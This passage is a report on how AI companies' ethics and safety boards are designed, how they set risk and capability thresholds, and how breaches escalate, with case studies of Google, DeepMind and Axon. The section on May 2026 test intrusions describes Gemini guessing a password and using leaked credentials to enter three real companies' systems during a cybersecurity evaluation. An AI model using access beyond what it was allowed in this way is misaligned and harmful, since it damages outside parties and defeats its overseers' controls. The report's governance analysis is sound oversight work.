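# Ethics and Safety Boards at AI Companies: How They Set Risk Thresholds and Handle Violations

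## What an ethics board is and what it can decide

An ethics board at an AI company is a standing group that reviews the company's conduct or systems on ethical or safety grounds. Some boards consist of employees and some of outsiders, and they may be called councils, committees, advisory groups or oversight boards. They often consider whether the company may release a new AI model, and on what conditions. A board's conclusion is advisory if the company may ignore it, and binding if a contract, a charter or a law obliges the company to follow it.

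An ethics board differs from a company's board of directors, its safety team and its outside auditors. The directors govern the company in law. They set its priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its chief executive. An ethics board has none of those powers unless somebody grants them. A safety team tests models and builds safeguards, and an ethics board judges whether the results are good enough. An outside auditor checks the company against a stated standard and finishes when it delivers its report, whereas an ethics board stays in place from one release to the next.

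*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) concedes that such boards have no original role in a company, because other parts of the organisation could do whatever a board does and may already be doing it. It still argues for having one on the basis of defence in depth, the engineering idea that several imperfect barriers stop more accidents than a single one. By this argument, a board is useful only if it sometimes stops something that the other barriers let through.

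### The five design choices

Schuett and colleagues break the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. They reason from organisational logic and a few cases, and give no figures for harms that boards have prevented.

An ethics board's responsibilities determine which decisions it sees. They could include advising the board of directors, overseeing releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. Overseeing releases probably affects harm most directly, because the company can still withhold a dangerous model at that point. But an ethics board with only this task gets involved late and has no say over what the company chose to build. Advising the directors lets it influence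 earlier decisions about research priorities, partnerships and fundraising, but only if the directors take risk seriously and have the means to act. Helping with risk assessments can backfire, since staff who expect the ethics board to catch their errors may check their work less carefully. Reviewing risk management adds little if the company already has internal audit (employees who independently check the company's controls), but a good deal if it doesn't.

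A board's legal structure determines whether its decisions can bind the company. An external board is a separate legal entity, so it can sign a contract in which the company agrees to follow its decisions. The only ethics board with binding power that Schuett and colleagues could point to in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. An internal board consists of employees, who get information more easily and understand better how the company works. However, management can disband an internal board at will, and its members may have to contradict the people who decide on their careers. It is also very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding.

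Even if a contract makes the board's decisions binding, the board cannot force the company to withdraw a model. The worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is liability for the breach. A company that expects billions from a release may accept the penalty, so the size of the penalty matters as much as whether the decisions are formally binding. Few companies are likely to sign such a contract, because it would limit their choices.

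Membership affects both independence and competence. The company usually has to choose the first members, either through its board of directors or through a special committee, and poor choices can end the board. Google cancelled an outside council in 2019, one week after announcing it, amid protests over its appointments. If the board then picks its own new members, the company has a harder time influencing it. Schuett and colleagues would allow the removal of a member only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never for the substance of a decision. The boards they looked at had between 8 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases and have a wider range of expertise, while a single conflict of interest matters more on a small one. None of the external boards they found required full-time work, which is a problem if members have to check a complicated risk assessment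 before a release date.

Voting rules affect whether a board can stop something quickly. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if the rules require only a majority of those present and seven attend, four votes are enough. Stricter requirements make a board less likely to act, and the effect of not acting depends on the company's rules for releases. If a board cannot reach its quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote), a release that needs its approval is blocked, but one that can proceed unless the board objects goes ahead. A board that can meet only at the company's request will also be of little use in an emergency.

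If the ethics board's decisions are binding, the contract must specify whether the company can override them. One option in the paper is to let the board of directors override a decision by the same majority that the ethics board reached. An advisory board can put pressure on the company by publishing its view, or its members can resign, as nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, did in 2022. Whether this influences a company depends on how much it fears bad publicity, losing employees or a shareholder revolt.

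The remaining choice is how the board gets money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta reduces this leverage by funding a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the board, whose annual budget Schuett and colleagues put at $20 million. Information is probably harder to secure than money. An external board sees only what is public and what the company shares, and the company can withhold documents, send them late or bury the important page in a long file. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board cultivate trusted employees and cross-check what they report, since whistleblowers may be as biased toward alarm as managers are toward reassurance. A board can also hire its own experts, although it will sometimes pay for a check that the company has already commissioned.

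### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A board that reviews releases needs a standard for what is too dangerous. The most direct one is a risk threshold, the highest level of risk that a company or regulator treats as acceptable, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require the operator to keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

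AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers required safeguards. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hacking threshold that would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model from before 2026 had completed all 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

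Koessler and colleagues argue for relying on tests of a model's abilities rather than risk estimates mainly because risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents, so estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgment, and the outcomes that matter most are rare and extreme. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and which targets are vulnerable. Tests of a model's abilities give much less uncertain results, though they are still far from exact. Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and that the rate rises as testers give the model more computing power.

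A model's capabilities are an imperfect stand-in for risk because how capable it is doesn't always match how dangerous it is. The same model poses a larger risk if anyone can download and modify it than if only a few vetted customers can query it. The risk also depends on how many people are willing to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. They propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed the limit. Under this approach, release decisions rest mainly on the capability threshold, and risk estimates are a secondary consideration.

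There is little sign that companies have taken the first step of setting a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic risk, against 65 criteria. None of the twelve stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented a process for choosing one. Some stated part of this. OpenAI, for example, quantified severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses) but gave no probability at which it would become unacceptable. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises.

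The companies also define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies in July 2026. They found that Google DeepMind's referred to additional expected harm and OpenAI's to what a model can do, while Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

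### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fears that terrorists will use its new model to carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, and it has set a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year for that event. Its analysts expect 20 attempts a year. They give each attempt a 0.1% chance of success if the attackers get the model's full help, and they estimate that the safeguards against giving such help fail 1% of the time. For simplicity, an attempt without the model's help never succeeds. The yearly risk is then:

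20 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

This is twice the threshold, so the company refuses the release. Its engineers go back to work and bring the failure rate of the safeguards down to 0.4%:

20 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 0.00008, or 0.8 in 10,000

Now the company allows the release. The 0.8 in 10,000 is the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. (The sum is strictly the expected number of successful attacks a year, but for values this small that nearly equals the chance of at least one.) Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, add up the results for all routes of attack, and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They stress that many of their inputs are their own illustrative judgments.

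The calculation involves three separate powers, which need not lie in the same hands: setting the threshold, estimating the risk, and accepting what remains.

Whoever sets the risk threshold can decide whether a model is acceptable before any analyst assesses it. According to figures that Koessler and colleagues cite, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit for such an accident at 1 in a billion. The risk from the model with the improved safeguards would still be 80,000 times the Swiss limit. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set thresholds, because the harm would fall on people outside the company, whose interests it has weak incentives to protect. If regulators do not act, companies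 should at least set their own thresholds.

The power to estimate risk is less visible and may matter more. Suppose the engineers had left the safeguards alone, at a failure rate of 1%, and the analysts had lowered the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 0.04%. The result is again 0.8 in 10,000 and the release goes ahead, although nothing about the model has changed. With so little data, it would be hard to show that the analysts were wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask outside assessors to estimate one step of the attack each, so that no one person controls the total.

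Accepting the residual risk means deciding to go ahead despite it. Under a strict rule this is a formality, since a risk of 2 in 10,000 fails and 0.8 in 10,000 passes. Real policies leave more room for judgment. A chief executive might want to accept 2 in 10,000 because a competitor is about to release a similar model anyway. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that allowed the company to judge its safeguards relative to what competitors do. Discretion can also make the decision stricter. Under a scheme with two limits, like the nuclear one, a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 might still be too high if an inexpensive measure could reduce it to 0.2.

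So an ethics board that can only comment on the residual risk works with a limit and an estimate that other people chose. It can object to a release that fails the company's test, but it can do little about a test that is too easy. Outsiders can do even less, because none of the twelve companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored specified a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users may get around them. The policies contain no equivalent of the 1% and the 0.4% in the example, so nobody outside the companies could repeat the calculation.

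### The steps of escalation

A threshold is only useful if the company keeps to it. Noncompliance means that the company breaches its own safety policy or a legal duty. Escalation means passing a concern or a breach to a person or body with more authority, inside or outside the company. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a model. The research lead is determined to release it anyway and threatens to dismiss the engineer for speaking up. For the concern to have an effect, someone has to detect the flaw, report it and investigate it, and somebody with the power to stop the release has to make a decision. If management refuses, someone has to appeal and, if all else fails, disclose the concern outside the company. The process can fail at any of these steps.

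In this case, the engineer has already noticed the flaw. More often, detection depends on tests before a release and monitoring afterwards. That monitoring is weak. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on watching released models for new kinds of risk.

Employees who report a flaw need a channel that does not run through the research lead, and an ethics board can provide one. The board is likely to be more independent than line management. Unlike a journalist, it also already has a confidential relationship with the company, which matters when knowledge of the flaw is itself dangerous. Employees have to know about the channel and trust it, and they should have another route for complaints about the person who receives complaints. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic committed to let staff report breaches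 anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, and to set up a route to the board of directors for reports about that executive's conduct.

Investigators then have to establish whether the engineer is right. They need documents, access to staff, technical skill and a fair amount of time, and a part-time ethics board may lack several of these. Internal audit would be the natural team to check whether the company has followed its own policy, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving it.

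A confirmed flaw stops a release only if someone with the power to stop it acts. An advisory board can only recommend a halt. Koessler and colleagues suggest that when the estimated risk exceeds the threshold, a company should have to notify its board of directors or a regulator, which might hold a veto or have to give permission before the company proceeds. Companies' published policies make weaker commitments. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies commit to halting development when safeguards fall short, and none scored above 50%. xAI, one of the four that scored 50%, promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

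If management refuses to stop, the appeal goes to the board of directors, which can replace the chief executive. Directors often work part-time and rely on information from the managers whose decision is in dispute. An appeal is therefore more likely to succeed if the ethics board can speak to the directors without going through management, ideally to a committee that deals with risk. Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored highly on oversight of this kind at the level of the board of directors.

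If the directors side with management, the remaining option is to disclose the matter outside the company. An ethics board can help the engineer find a lawyer, or advise on going to a government agency or the press. Schuett and colleagues think this role is promising but delicate, because a badly handled disclosure can spread dangerous information or ruin the person who made it. The public cannot count on outside evaluators to disclose problems instead, because none of the twelve companies committed to letting them write up their findings without interference. California's SB-53, a statute on the safety of advanced AI, helps somewhat by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. But as Anterola and colleagues note, the law does not penalise a developer for failing to meet a standard shared across companies, so a company whose framework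 promises little has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

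## Google's cancelled outside council and DeepMind's internal committees

In March 2019 Google set up an external ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and closed it nine days later. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, has mostly relied on internal committees. These committees now review Google's largest models, although it has become harder for outsiders to tell which committee makes which decisions.

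### The council of 2019

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that applied Google's AI to drone footage. Among other things, the principles barred the company from using AI to develop weapons (NDTV, 2019). According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, Google created the council to avoid another such backlash.

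Google's head of global affairs announced the council on 26 March. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, said it would consider hard questions that arose under the principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google (2019) similarly wrote in its own document on the council that it would offer perspectives "to inform our work". The members would serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Google would publish a summary of the discussions by the end of the year.

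Five of the eight members were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. William Burns had been US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a drone company, and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

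Acquisti withdrew within days, saying that the council was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. They objected to her views, which they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Critics had also objected to the appointment of a drone executive, according to TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*. On 4 April Walker added a note to his announcement saying that the council could not work as Google had wanted "in the current environment", so the company was ending it and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

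Some of the council's faults lay in its appointments. Google chose all eight members itself, and it gave a seat to the head of a drone company less than a year after a staff revolt over military drones. One argument for the choices is that Google's products reach people of every political persuasion, and a council of like-minded academics might have had little standing with many of them. But the council also needed the trust of Google's employees, who would have had to give it information and carry out its advice, and it lost that trust before its work began.

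Better appointments might have prevented the council's cancellation, but it still would have had nothing to decide. Walker's announcement did not give members a right to see documents, require Google to respond to their advice or tie their meetings to product releases. At a conference that week, Walker said he wanted to see "what agenda they want to set", so the members would also have had to choose their own topics. Four meetings a year would have been too few to review releases anyway. Google, rather than the council, would have published the report.

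The announcement also contained no procedure for removing a member. Once employees had demanded James's removal, Google could keep her over their objections, dismiss her for her opinions, or end the council. Dismissing her would have shown the other members that their seats depended on the company's goodwill. The council seems never to have met, and it influenced no decision about Google's technology.

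### DeepMind's earlier bodies

DeepMind's founders had wanted outside control much earlier. When Google bought the company in 2014, press reports said that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Journalists later reported that the board met once, at SpaceX in 2015, and then lapsed. If that is right, Google met the condition only nominally. Google also never published the board's membership, which made it harder for outsiders to object when the board stopped meeting.

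The Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health worked much more openly. DeepMind set it up in 2016 to scrutinise its work with British hospitals, which included an app that warned doctors of kidney injuries. Its members were outsiders, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, and it published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. It needed some independence, because in July 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In its second report, the panel warned that DeepMind Health might gain excessive monopoly power. A few months later Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel, which had no say in the reorganisation, came to an end.

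DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would have made the lab more independent of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Legal separation might have let DeepMind bind Google by contract, which a committee inside Google cannot do.

The internal Institutional Review Committee is the older DeepMind committee most likely to have affected a release. It oversaw the company's human rights policy, and Schuett and colleagues credit it with a "key role" in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. DeepMind had to decide whether to share a tool that could speed up medical research but might also help someone use biology to cause harm. It consulted more than 30 outside experts, and in 2021 it published the code and a free database of predicted structures.

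It is hard to say how much of this was the committee's doing. A committee can play a key role by changing a plan or by carefully checking one the researchers already favoured. The committee changed the decision only if it ruled out an option or added a condition that the researchers had not proposed. AlphaFold was also an easy test in one respect, since DeepMind gave up little revenue by following the committee's advice.

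### Who approves a Gemini model

The main policy on dangerous capabilities is now the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. It applies to Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. The latest version Google DeepMind listed in July was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. In the cyber domain, for example, a model reaches this level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The framework also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

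Staff first run early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to one of these levels. If the model passes an alert threshold, set somewhat below the critical level, they analyse the risk and plan a response. They then build safeguards and estimate the residual risk. For a model at a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the residual risk is acceptable. The model may be released only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts that risk.

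The framework does not identify this function. Under an earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025), response plans went for review and approval to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) The AGI Safety Council was also to review periodically how well the company was applying the framework. Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omitted these names and a sentence that had allowed for pausing deployment or further development.

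| Version | Approval required before | Bodies named | Explicit option to put work on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | general availability | three councils, as examples | yes, for deployment and development |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | external deployment, and large-scale internal use for AI research risks | none | no |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | external deployment, and high-risk internal use for AI research and misalignment risks | none | no |

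The removal of the councils' names may be a smaller loss than it looks. "Such as" and "and/or" in version 2.0 already left Google free to choose the reviewer. The newer versions also require approval for more kinds of deployment, and a company that reorganises its committees has a practical reason to leave their names out of a public policy. Still, outsiders could once ask a named council whether it had approved a particular plan, and they can no longer learn from the framework which body to ask.

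The governance section of version 3.1 is one paragraph long. In it, Google states that it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls for more substance on governance. According to the commentary, the framework leaves open which people make which decisions and whether any of them can stop a deployment. It also doesn't explain the escalation procedures or how Google settles disagreements between its teams.

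Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (February 2026) that model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". This forum is probably the governance function that the framework refers to, at least for most releases, though Google does not equate the two. In the same report, Google describes an AGI Futures Council made up of its senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. The council gives recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks, and Google does not describe it as having a role in individual releases.

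The older councils still existed in March 2026. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding internal group that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it. The council is advisory and has made recommendations on whether a project should continue and on what conditions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council.

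Google does not specify in the framework who appoints the members of these bodies, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. The known chairs are all senior employees. A chief operating officer who thinks a release is unsafe can do more about it than an outside professor who attends four meetings a year, but she also shares responsibility for the commercial results of the company whose plans she is judging.

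On paper, one of these bodies can block a release. The framework makes approval a condition of release, which implies that the Launch Review forum can also refuse. But the condition comes from Google's own policy, which Google can rewrite. Fines under California's SB-53 might make the condition more binding, and a release with no approval at all would presumably be a violation. A release that a senior executive approved over a committee's objection might not be, because Google could call that executive the appropriate governance function.

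The standard for approval is also loose. Google sets no maximum probability of harm, so a reviewer who wanted to refuse approval would have no numerical limit to cite. Reviewers may consider whether competitors already offer a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release would add less risk. The company concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". For misuse risks, safeguards have to be adequate only before external deployment. A model whose safeguards are inadequate can still be used inside Google, and its developers can keep training it if the security around it is adequate. Google itself sets the threshold, estimates the risk and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

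On 30 September 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts because hackers might misuse it, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that, in the model's safety summary, Google could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds. A review body ought to make a difference in a case like this. However, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, explained the phased release, and The Standard's report mentions no committee that had asked for it. The restriction is evidence that Google sometimes delays a release for safety reasons, but it doesn't show that a committee required the delay.

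### What happens after a breach

The framework has few provisions for noncompliance. Google reviews it at least once a year, and earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The review includes an assessment of adherence, and unnamed corporate governance bodies then look at the result. The only consequences Google lists are possible updates to its risk domains, thresholds, tests and safeguards. If the review found that a team had skipped a required approval, the framework would not require anyone to withdraw the model, discipline a manager or tell the public.

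It also contains no channel for employees to report a breach, such as the anonymous line that Anthropic has promised its staff, though Google may well have one in its internal policies. Google "aims" to inform government authorities when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this does not cover breaches that create no such risk.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the AI Principles

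Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, labelled it experimental, and published a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits) about three weeks later. Critics said the card was late and lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it had kept them.

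Version 2.0 of the framework, in force at the time, would not have settled the argument. In it, Google said only that it aimed to inform governments about some dangerous models, and it set no deadline for publishing test results. The approval rule applied to "general availability" of a model that had reached a critical level. Read literally, the rule let Google open an experimental model to the public before approval was due, so a product team's choice of label could determine when the reviewers had to act.

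Google closed most of this gap in version 3.0, which applies the rule to external deployments in general. Version 3.1 has a narrower exception that lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. The reviewers still decide, but they may have less evidence.

The documentation for Argon was far longer. Mowshowitz counted 217 pages in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes sections on independent external testing. The report is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October, two weeks after the first outsiders received the model. The delay matters less than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro because those outsiders were a vetted group. Mowshowitz still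 found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant.

In February 2025, Google also revised its AI Principles, the standard that the Responsibility and Safety Council applies. It dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later, Google said the revision reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" and did not mention any council's involvement.

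Before the revision, a reviewer could object to a weapons project by citing an explicit ban. Afterwards, the reviewer had to argue from more general commitments about benefits and harms, which leave management more room to disagree. One argument for the new principles is that democratic governments need access to AI for their defence. Whether or not that is right, the council judges projects against principles that management can change, so management can remove the basis for an objection without overruling the council.

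### The test intrusions of May 2026

In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an Israeli firm that evaluates AI models for several developers, ran the test, and a bug in its environment had given the model access to the internet. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case Gemini was asked to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and it guessed a password for the real company's service. In the other two, it searched the web, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them to get in.

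The public learned of this only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed the story. Google said it had notified the authorities. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the company thought it did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its security vice president, Heather Adkins, pointed out that the model had stopped in all three cases. That counts in the model's favour, but it stopped after it had entered other companies' systems, and the barrier meant to keep it off the internet had failed.

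The accounts of when the intrusions were discovered, and who knew about them, are hard to reconcile. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular informed Google in late July, and Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories then. But according to NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test*, Adkins said that the incidents came to light during the evaluation. Both statements could be true if Irregular noticed the intrusions in May and took two months to tell Google, or if "the evaluation" included a later review of the logs. Google kept the matter from the public for about seven weeks if it learned of the intrusions in late July, or closer to four months if its staff knew in May.

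Adkins said that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. None of these press accounts mentions the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, the Launch Review forum or Alphabet's directors, so it is unclear whether the security team escalated the matter or whether any review body helped decide not to disclose it publicly. Version 3.1 of Google's framework had been in force for only a few weeks when the intrusions happened. It refers to escalation procedures but has no rule for accidents during testing, so Google could keep the matter within its security team without clearly violating the framework.

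## Axon's ethics board and the two decisions that tested it

Axon makes equipment for police forces, mainly body cameras and the Taser, a weapon that disables people with an electric shock. Its ethics board left an unusually full public record. The board published its rules, its members' pay and its reasoning, and the members who resigned in 2022 published their side of the dispute. However, Axon is not a frontier AI developer, and the board never had to judge a large general-purpose model.

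### How the board worked

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in April 2018 and promised one or two public reports a year on the board's work, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI focused ethics board*. The board's purpose was to advise the company on new AI-powered policing technologies, "not to formally approve particular products", according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

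In June 2019 the board had eleven members from fields such as computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, became its chair. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined. About 40 advocacy groups wrote to the new board that no safeguard could make live face recognition on body cameras acceptable, and that a review would be illegitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. The board reprinted the letter in its report and conceded that it was less diverse than it should be.

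Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, up to $15,000 in total. Some members refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. The meetings usually took two days, and a subcommittee on face recognition held calls in between. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that Friedman directed, drafted the agendas and helped write the reports. Axon gave it $20,000 towards its costs.

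The ethics board's main protection was a set of six operating principles, which it framed as commitments from Axon. The company would let the board discuss any new AI application with substantial ethical risks, and would consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. Axon would also explain its algorithms and describe the data behind them. Employees could take concerns to an Axon manager outside the AI team's chain of command, or to a board member who served as ombudsperson. None of the principles gave the ethics board a way to reach Axon's board of directors, or a remedy if Axon broke a commitment.

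In its first year, the board reported that Axon had never refused a request for information, although members once learned about a product's development only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. In return, the members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could talk about a technology once Axon had made it public but not about products that Axon dropped, so the public record would not show whether the board had privately talked Axon out of a product.

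### Face recognition on body cameras

The board spent more of its first year on face recognition than on any other technology. It examined three uses that it thought would be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three were harder than expected. Identifying the driver could spare her a trip to the police station, for example, but the board could not establish how often that problem arose. Asking for her consent would not settle the matter either, because people often feel unable to refuse a police officer.

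The board's general objection was that the technology did not work well enough. A vendor's claim of 99% accuracy means little without the test conditions, and body cameras move and often film in poor light. The board preferred to count false positives and false negatives separately. A false positive could lead an officer to treat an innocent person as a wanted criminal, and a false negative could cause an officer to overlook a missing child. Both errors were more common for people of colour, women and young people.

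The board therefore set two minimum conditions for face recognition on body cameras. The technology had to be far more accurate, and it had to perform equally well across races, genders and other groups. If it met both conditions, the board would reconsider the question, but it left open whether it could ever approve the technology. It also wanted any use to go through an open democratic process first. The board set no numerical threshold for either condition, so it would have had to judge for itself when the technology had improved enough.

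Axon responded on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out. The Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) announced that the company had agreed to keep face recognition off its products. However, according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, Smith said only that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time". The board had asked Axon not to develop such products for either its cameras or its online evidence database. Smith promised only not to sell them on cameras, for an unspecified period.

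Axon also seems to have given up little at the time. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, although it was following the research and doing some of its own. The board therefore did not stop a launch. It still had a real effect for an advisory body, because it probably turned a lack of immediate plans into a public commitment, which made a later change of course more noticeable.

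A better example of the board's influence might be Axon's withdrawal of a software tool for collecting data from social media. The members claimed some of the credit when they resigned, but gave no details.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan for a Taser that could be mounted on drones and robots. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of deliberation. The board considered only what it saw as the strongest case for the weapon. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun instead. If they could fire a Taser from a drone, they might not have to kill anyone.

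The board designed a pilot programme with every safeguard it thought necessary, then voted on whether even that pilot should go ahead. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before it could be fired, and a human would have to make each decision to fire. All but one member wanted police departments to get approval from legislators. Axon would publish information about each use and disable the drones of any department that misused them. As with face recognition, the board required high accuracy but declined to set exact benchmarks.

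The evidence on whether Tasers reduce police violence was mixed. A Chicago study found that overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers and that gun use did not fall, although force incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. In a Las Vegas study, officers did use Tasers in place of more serious force, but the study used a training exercise in which nobody was in danger.

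In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. The four in favour thought that the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The eight against also took the possibility of fewer shootings seriously, but doubted that the safeguards would work. Most of them depended on police departments enforcing their own rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. A careful pilot with a well-run department would be weak evidence of what would happen once Axon sold the drone widely.

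The members also disagreed about how Axon would affect its competitors. Some thought that if Axon was first to market, it could set a high standard for everyone else. Others thought it could make armed police drones seem normal and encourage rivals to sell them without the safeguards.

### The announcement and the resignations

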